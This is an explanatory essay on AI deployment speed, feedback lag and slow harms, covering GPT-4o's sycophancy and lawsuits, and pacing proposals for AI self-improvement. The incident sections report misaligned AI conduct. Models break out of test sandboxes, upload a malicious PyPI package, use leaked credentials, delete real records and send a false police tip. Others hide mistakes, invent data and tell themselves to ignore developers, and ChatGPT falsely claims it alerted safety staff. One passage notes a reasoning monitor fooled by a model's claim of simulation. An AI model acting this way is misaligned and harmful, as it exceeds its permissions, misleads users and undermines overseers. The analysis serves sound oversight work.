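The best argument for iterative deployment is that no laboratory can reproduce everything that people will do with a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few of the company's staff used a new model under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added safeguards and then restored limited use. Animal tests likewise failed to reveal what fialuridine would do to patients.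 An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can also replace it for everyone in about a day, while a drug company has to recover pills from thousands of pharmacies and homes.

### The flattering update

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April 2025 update added a score based on how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main score, which had held flattery in check. ("Sycophancy" is the usual term among AI researchers for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

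Before the release, the automated test results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

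An A/B test resembles one of Google's canary releases, in which engineers look for failed requests. But OpenAI was measuring approval, which flattery tends to increase, so the fault made the results look better. A larger test with the same measure would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The feedback lag was about five days.

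Users noticed the change quickly because it affected ordinary conversations and could be seen in a single answer. But any psychological harm from it might have taken much longer to appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update started a delusion in a few of them, restoring the old version would not necessarily have ended it.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and decided that problems with a model's personality could block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment rather than a number. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, and promised to announce even small changes along with their known limitations. These were sensible fixes for the fault it had found. However, the rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, and most of the dated harms alleged in the later lawsuits fall before the update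 or after the rollback.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024, according to PPC Land. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, claiming that GPT-4o had made their son psychologically dependent and then encouraged his suicide (Hendrix, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT was giving him harmful information by January 2025. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. If that is right, the company already had the warning in its records, and the delay was in acting on it.

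OpenAI denies responsibility. The company argued in its court filing that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his statements to the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats.

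Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. Four concern people who died by suicide, and three concern people who survived what their lawyers describe as delusions or a mental breakdown. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to release it before a Google model (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). The Express Tribune reports that OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and was reviewing them.

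The alleged delays vary widely. One man who died in July 2025 had used ChatGPT since 2023, and his family's lawyers say his conversations changed when GPT-4o arrived, up to 14 months before his death. Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness, had also used ChatGPT since 2023, for recipes and emails, and began discussing mathematics with it in May 2025. Brooks alleges that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a discovery that could break advanced security systems, and that within a month he was close to a mental-health crisis.

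| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | ChatGPT is giving Raine harmful information by this month, his parents allege |
| April 2025 | Raine dies; OpenAI releases and withdraws the flattering update |
| May to August 2025 | Two psychiatric crises and three deaths that later suits blame on ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model; Raine's parents sue |
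| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI announces its main response |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue |

The flattery incident could have served as a warning about these slower harms, just as nerve damage could have been a warning about thalidomide. On 2 May 2025 OpenAI wrote that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Its main response came almost six months later, and at least three of the four deaths in the November suits happened in between. Nobody has shown that a faster response would have prevented them.

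### From the first suit to the states' suits

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was meant to prevent. A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer.

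OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health clinicians and other doctors on the October response, an update to GPT-5. The update came at least nine months after the first harm alleged in the Raine suit. In that time OpenAI released at least six more language models: GPT-4.5 in February, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini in April, and GPT-5 in August.

That count may exaggerate how much the risk grew, because most people use whichever model ChatGPT offers by default, and only GPT-5 became the default. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. A longer step interval would have delayed this improvement along with any new risks.

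OpenAI took longer to withdraw GPT-4o than to withdraw the flattering update, partly because some users were attached to the model. OpenAI removed it when GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 but, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, brought it back within 24 hours after paying customers objected. OpenAI (2026) says these users liked the model's warmth and wanted more time to switch. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, though its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still build the model into their own products.

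OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court had combined several of the lawsuits into one proceeding and that lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue, claiming that OpenAI had concealed serious risks (PBS NewsHour, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026).

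The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they claim that the company designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. The states also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages, and some of their demands would restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can show that the models share human values.

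OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter limits. According to company figures reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar purposes. An average is a poor guide to the few who use it for hours, and the lawsuits are mostly about people like them.

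### How common the signs are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the shares of users who show signs of distress in a given week. City AM's *ChatGPT* converts the first share into about 560,000 people, which implies 800 million weekly users. The other numbers below use the same total.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
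| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve, and outsiders cannot check them without its data.

These figures count people in distress, whatever the cause. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any given week even without a chatbot. ChatGPT may make some of them worse, others may turn to it because they are already unwell, and it may persuade some to get help. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare similar people who did and did not use it, or who used different versions. In a staged rollout, OpenAI could compare versions by choosing at random who receives the new one first, then following both groups for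 months.

The lawsuits can't settle the general question either. If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the world's average rate, about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be about 72,000 deaths a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen suits are therefore no evidence that the rate has risen. But if ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and the total would look much the same. A court can examine one person's conversations in detail, which may be convincing in that case but won't show how common such cases are.

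The October response includes better evidence that GPT-4o's answers could have been safer. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

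The difference was larger in OpenAI's automated test. On more than 1,000 hard mental-health conversations, 92% of the updated GPT-5's answers were rated acceptable, compared with 27% of the August version's. Some of that gain may come from how OpenAI chose the questions. OpenAI says it built the new tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a model retested on questions it failed will usually do better even without an update. Both comparisons measure what the model wrote, not whether users recovered or fell ill.

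### Why usage data can hide slow harm

OpenAI can see far more of its users' behaviour than Grünenthal could, but rare harm is hard to find even in complete records. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and an automatic detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would flag 630 correctly and about 10,000 by mistake, so only about 6% of the flagged users would show those signs. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its detectors to medical tests for rare diseases.

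A/B tests also have to be large. Suppose an update immediately doubles the share of users with these signs, from 0.07% to 0.14% a week. A one-week test would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. If the extra cases instead take four months to appear on average, with exponentially distributed delays, only about 6% of them appear in the first week, and the test would need about 7.4 million users in each group. A smaller test lasting several months would expose far fewer people to the risk but delay the update.

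Common measures of success can also mislead. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot uses it more and may rate it highly. Someone who is hospitalized or dies stops sending messages, and in the usage data looks like a customer who has lost interest. Judging the product by its active users would leave these people out, just as the asbestos plants' annual party for pensioners included only those who had survived.

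Some dangers are visible only across several conversations, since a question may look harmless on its own but not alongside what the same person wrote the week before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a remedy that the company announced in May 2026, two years after GPT-4o's release. When a model detects a serious risk, it writes a short note that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's own tests of risk that emerged across conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The notes shorten the time it takes to detect that one person is in danger, but OpenAI would still have to follow what happens to users to find out whether a model is harming people in general.

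Users' reports are another source of evidence, if the company collects them and looks for patterns. According to the November suits, Brooks asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's safety staff, and it falsely told him it had. He then emailed the company several times. The first response was automated, but a support agent eventually wrote that his case went beyond "typical hallucinations or errors" and revealed a critical failure in the safeguards.

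## AI releases in 2025 and 2026: how fast models followed and how late faults were found

OpenAI released at least six other language models while the harms now blamed on GPT-4o were building up. Comparing how long AI companies wait between models with how long a fault in a model goes unnoticed can show whether that was unusual.

### The release calendar

| Month | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
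| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | |
| March 2025 | | | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | | |
| May 2025 | | Claude Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| September 2025 | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | |
| October 2025 | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | |
| February 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
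| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | | |
| April 2026 | | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 | |
| May 2026 | | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| June 2026 | | Claude Mythos 5 | |
| September 2026 | | Claude Mythos 5.1 | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | |

Based on the dates in the table, Anthropic had a new release every 1.9 months on average, and OpenAI had one every 2.6 months up to March 2026. The gaps between Google's main models were eight months and then three. The table leaves out some models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4, so some of the real gaps were shorter. At least one of the three companies released a model in 11 of the 14 months from February 2025 to March 2026.

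Some gaps between models were short. Wikipedia's *Claude (language model)* dates Opus 4.8 to 28 May 2026. Twelve days later METR (2026), a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents, published the results of its pre-release test of Mythos 5.

Not every release increases the risk. Haiku 4.5 is a small, cheap model, and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in some of Anthropic's later tests. But release dates don't capture every step, because companies run new models before they release them. An early version of Opus 4.6 was already taking security tests in January 2026, the month before its release. In mid-July, only Anthropic could use its strongest model, which its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2.

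### Faults that came to light months later

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Fortune (2026), the disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents.

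Three Anthropic models attacked real systems during exercises that asked them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

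The search had missed some test runs, including a January break-in by the early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had written and done. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, and a closer look found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found another kind of fault on 28 September, nearly three weeks after it disclosed the January break-in. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders while making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police system marked the message as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic told the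 police on 7 October and the public on 9 October. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

| Fault | Happened | Found | Disclosed | Company's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models upload files to public websites | October 2025, January 2026 | No date reported | 16 September 2026 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
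| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 9 October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1, by 1 September 2026 |

All three incidents came to light after longer than the gap between model releases. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, and METR had published its results for Mythos 5.1 by day 45. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, during which Anthropic released at least six models. OpenAI disclosed the uploads eleven months after the first one, but it may have noticed them well before then.

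Anthropic's October report included other cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, unable to reach a scientific tool at a university, found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands. Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. It also used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to get data without paying the usual fee. Anthropic said the cases had minimal effect and, as far as it knew, involved no customer data. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

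In May 2026, Google's Gemini model guessed passwords to enter the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, and the story came out in September, about four months later.

### OpenAI's six reports and its deadlines

*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) lists the incidents OpenAI published on 16 September. Besides the uploads, one model searched the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked access keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. A group of agents put a workbook on a public site despite instructions to use only local files. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes and invent missing data. An unreleased model in the Astra family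 keeps summaries of long tasks, and OpenAI found 27 in which the model told itself to ignore its developers' messages.

Any OpenAI employee can now report a suspected case to the safety teams. OpenAI has set itself a deadline of six business days to publish a case that is ready, and twelve for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those that involve other organisations, will take longer. If the teams reject a report, the employee can appeal to senior management.

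These deadlines limit the delay after someone notices a fault, which was the shorter part of the delay in Philadelphia. Anthropic published that case nine business days after finding it, which would have met OpenAI's twelve-day limit, but the police would still have heard nothing for the first 72 days.

### Harm that anyone could have seen at once

The latency of these faults, in the sense used for drugs and asbestos, was close to zero. The false tip was in Anthropic's logs as soon as Haiku 4.5 sent it, and almost all of the feedback lag was detection lag. Each break-in run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened.

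Finding faults like these depends more on looking for them than on waiting longer. Anthropic has since built a monitor that watches for attempts to escape a test environment. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In later tests, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the earlier incidents. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5 had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this.

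Testing before release might also have revealed the fault, if anyone had thought of the right test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include a detailed assessment of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A year later, the same kind of audit did not reveal what Mythos 5 would do. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of the real internet with signs of a simulation and could not be solved within the permitted systems.

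In a test built after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so two runs would have had a 96% chance of exposing the behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did the same about 30% of the time, so ten runs would be enough for a similar chance. Both models acted only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was, so their rate on the real internet is uncertain.

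Waiting helps with this kind of fault only if people use the time to try new tests, as was true of Google's faulty usage-limit code in 2025.

Independent testers can find what a company has not looked for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise with the internet deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. By contrast, the three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006. At that rate, 43 runs would have had about a 0.2% chance of including one. (The two counts are not strictly comparable, since AISI's includes milder behaviour.)

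AISI published its findings on 4 August. Anthropic's full analysis followed 80 days later, on 23 October. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been through its own pre-release tests.

### The faults nobody has found yet

A list of known faults makes detection look faster than it is, because it leaves out faults not yet found. If a company takes 12 months on average to find a fault present at release, and the delays are exponentially distributed, then six months after release it will have found 39% of the faults. The average delay for those faults will be only 2.8 months, so an outsider who averaged the known cases would think the company was four times as fast as it was.

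This effect is strongest for the newest models. In early December 2026, Mythos 5.1 had been out for little more than three months, so any fault that takes longer to find was still unknown. Statisticians who study epidemics correct for the same effect when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms, but they need many dated cases to do it, and there are too few here.

The published cases can also overstate how long faults usually go unnoticed. A company that catches a fault in an hour may fix it without telling anyone, so few quickly found faults are published. The search that followed the Hugging Face break-in also turned up old cases all at once. The three cases in the table therefore show that some faults last through several releases, but they are a poor basis for estimating the average delay.

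*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report, says Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, the programs that safeguard a model by screening what it is asked and what it answers. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons.

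### Why a company that waits falls behind

A company that delays a model's release by six months loses six months of sales while its rivals keep selling. The delay may not make the public safer if a rival releases something equally dangerous in the meantime.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so *e* measures how much it minds losing.

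A little more safety benefits a team only if it wins, which it does with probability 1/n when all teams choose alike. But it also lowers the team's chance of winning, at a rate of 1/μ, and each lost victory costs e·s. The two effects balance where

s = μ / (n·e)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. If μ is 1, the chance of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) |
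|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

No team in the model wants a disaster, and every team would be better off if all of them were careful. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. AI companies share this kind of information when they publish benchmark scores with each release.

The model exaggerates the pressure because it has only one prize. A company that releases an AI system two months late loses customers but can win some back with the next one. The model fits better if the companies believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead for good.

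Reports about testing time are consistent with pressure to release quickly. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The plaintiffs' lawyers make a similar allegation about the testing time for GPT-4o.

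METR's tests of Mythos 5 were also quick. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the limit of the model's abilities. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate research projects that take several weeks, but that a more confident answer would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, plus the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee.

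### When companies stopped anyway

Some delays happened despite competition. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the later pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access.

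Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer for a new model.

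Anthropic also paused some AI training. The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

These pauses are evidence against the view that competition prevents any company from stopping. Shelving a finished model is expensive, and OpenAI did it while racing its competitors. But the companies paused in response to faults they had already seen, not to find out whether an apparently sound model would turn out to be harmful. An 11-day pause may be long enough to fix a known weakness, but it is much shorter than the time Anthropic took to notice the false tip (72 days) or the January break-in (seven months).

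OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that the industry should slow down. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that nobody has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. Companies in Armstrong and colleagues' model would take the same position, because each gains from caution only if the others are cautious too.

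### Whether to hold a strong model back

A company with a model that may be dangerous can release it, keep it for its own staff, or give it to a few outsiders. People who favour wide release argue that millions of users will find faults that a few hundred testers miss. METR gave this argument some support in its February 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, where it said it would have been less confident that Opus 4.6 was safe if the public had not already been using it.

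If a fault occurs once in 23,500 runs, about the rate of the July incidents, a company whose staff do 100 runs a day will wait nearly eight months on average for the first case. At a million runs a day, about 40 cases will occur on the first day.

Wide use reveals faults that arise in ordinary use, but someone still has to recognise them. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. The public had been using Haiku 4.5 for nine months when it sent the false tip, and Anthropic found out by going through its own records. Wide use may also miss the most dangerous faults. The break-ins happened in long security exercises without the usual safeguards, conditions that ordinary customers never see.

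The other argument for release is that a model that finds weaknesses in software can help the people who maintain the software to repair them. Opponents reply that a public release also gives attackers the model on the same day. An attacker needs only one weakness, while defenders have to find it, write a repair and persuade everyone to install it. If that takes three months and both sides get the model at once, attackers have up to three months to exploit the weakness. Giving defenders the model two months earlier would reduce that to one month.

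Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, was meant to give defenders a head start. For models that are good at hacking, this seems better than releasing them to everyone immediately or never releasing them, provided that the head start has an end date and rivals don't release an equally capable model first. As another compromise, Anthropic releases models such as Fable 5 generally, but with classifiers that block many cyberattacks. It calculates that these classifiers would have stopped the three incidents it disclosed in July.

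Keeping a model for the company's own use is harder to defend on safety grounds. It prevents misuse by outsiders, but staff may give the model access to valuable code and let it help build its successor. Some of the most serious risks are then already present, and far fewer people can notice them.

### What outsiders can see of internal models

Suppose a company finishes a stronger model every two months, uses each one internally, and releases every third one. If harm took six months to come to light, the company would have taken three more steps by then, but outsiders would count only one.

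Outside reviewers can correct this only if the company gives them access. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which covered the models the company had on 15 July, including Model 2. Anthropic argued in the report that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR gave its verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

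Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

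The favourable verdict is therefore short-lived. If a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, each more capable model removes some of the reason for confidence. Anthropic argued in part that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely, but that experience is weaker evidence when a company can overlook a break-in for seven months.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report to work from, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and by then METR had already published its test of Mythos 5.1.

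METR had much more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, and it means that competition can lead companies to withhold evidence about risky steps as well as shorten the time between them. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

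METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after 15 July.

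## The waiting period proposed for AI that improves AI

AI companies use their newest models to help build the next ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when each model helps build a more capable one, which then does the same. This can shorten the step interval, and a faulty model may already be working on its successor by the time anyone notices the fault. A waiting period would keep each new frontier model out of this work for a fixed time after its training.

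### How the proposal developed

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project suggested specific rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Under one of them, companies would have to wait for some period, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before they could use it for AI research.

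In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. They can learn a lot from current models, he argued, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

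Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a law for frontier AI companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and of frontier AI development in general.

The proposed waiting period would limit AI self-improvement by temporarily barring companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models. As quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The period is meant to draw a line between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and a model building its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Companies have long used AI for routine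 jobs, and nobody proposes to ban that. Amodei thinks a model may soon be able to build its successor in this way, and that this would be dangerous.

### Anthropic's 14-day trial and six-week delay

Anthropic has begun a shorter version on its own, as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Its staff can still use the model for safety and security work, according to *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan (Parekh, 2026). Amodei has said the company may lengthen the wait.

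On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had separately postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. This delay happens once, before the new model exists, whereas the 14-day wait comes after training and applies to every new frontier model.

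The reasons also differ. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve its security and its alignment work, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work and quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay.

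### Anna Wang's version

Under Anthropic's rule, staff could give a new model other work from the first day. Anna Wang had proposed a broader restriction on 11 November in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026). Under her proposal, a company could use a new model only for safety testing until the wait ended. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because faults in more capable models are harder to find quickly.

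Wang's waiting period starts when the company sends an auditor a hash, a short code computed from one saved version of the model. If the company altered that version afterwards, the code would no longer match. The company could keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered banning that too, but thought companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to counter a model that was already causing damage.

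| Proposal | Length of wait | What the new model may not do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, for a law | 60 to 90 days at first | Help improve later frontier models |
| Amodei, for Anthropic's trial | 14 days | Help make later models more capable |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Any work inside the company except safety testing |
| Lifland and colleagues | About 9 months | Help with AI research |

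Any such rule has to define which models are new enough to wait. If the rule covered only models at least 10% more capable than their predecessor, a company could avoid it by improving its model 9% at a time, and five such steps would make the model 54% more capable. Wang would prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so the second 9% step would trigger the rule.

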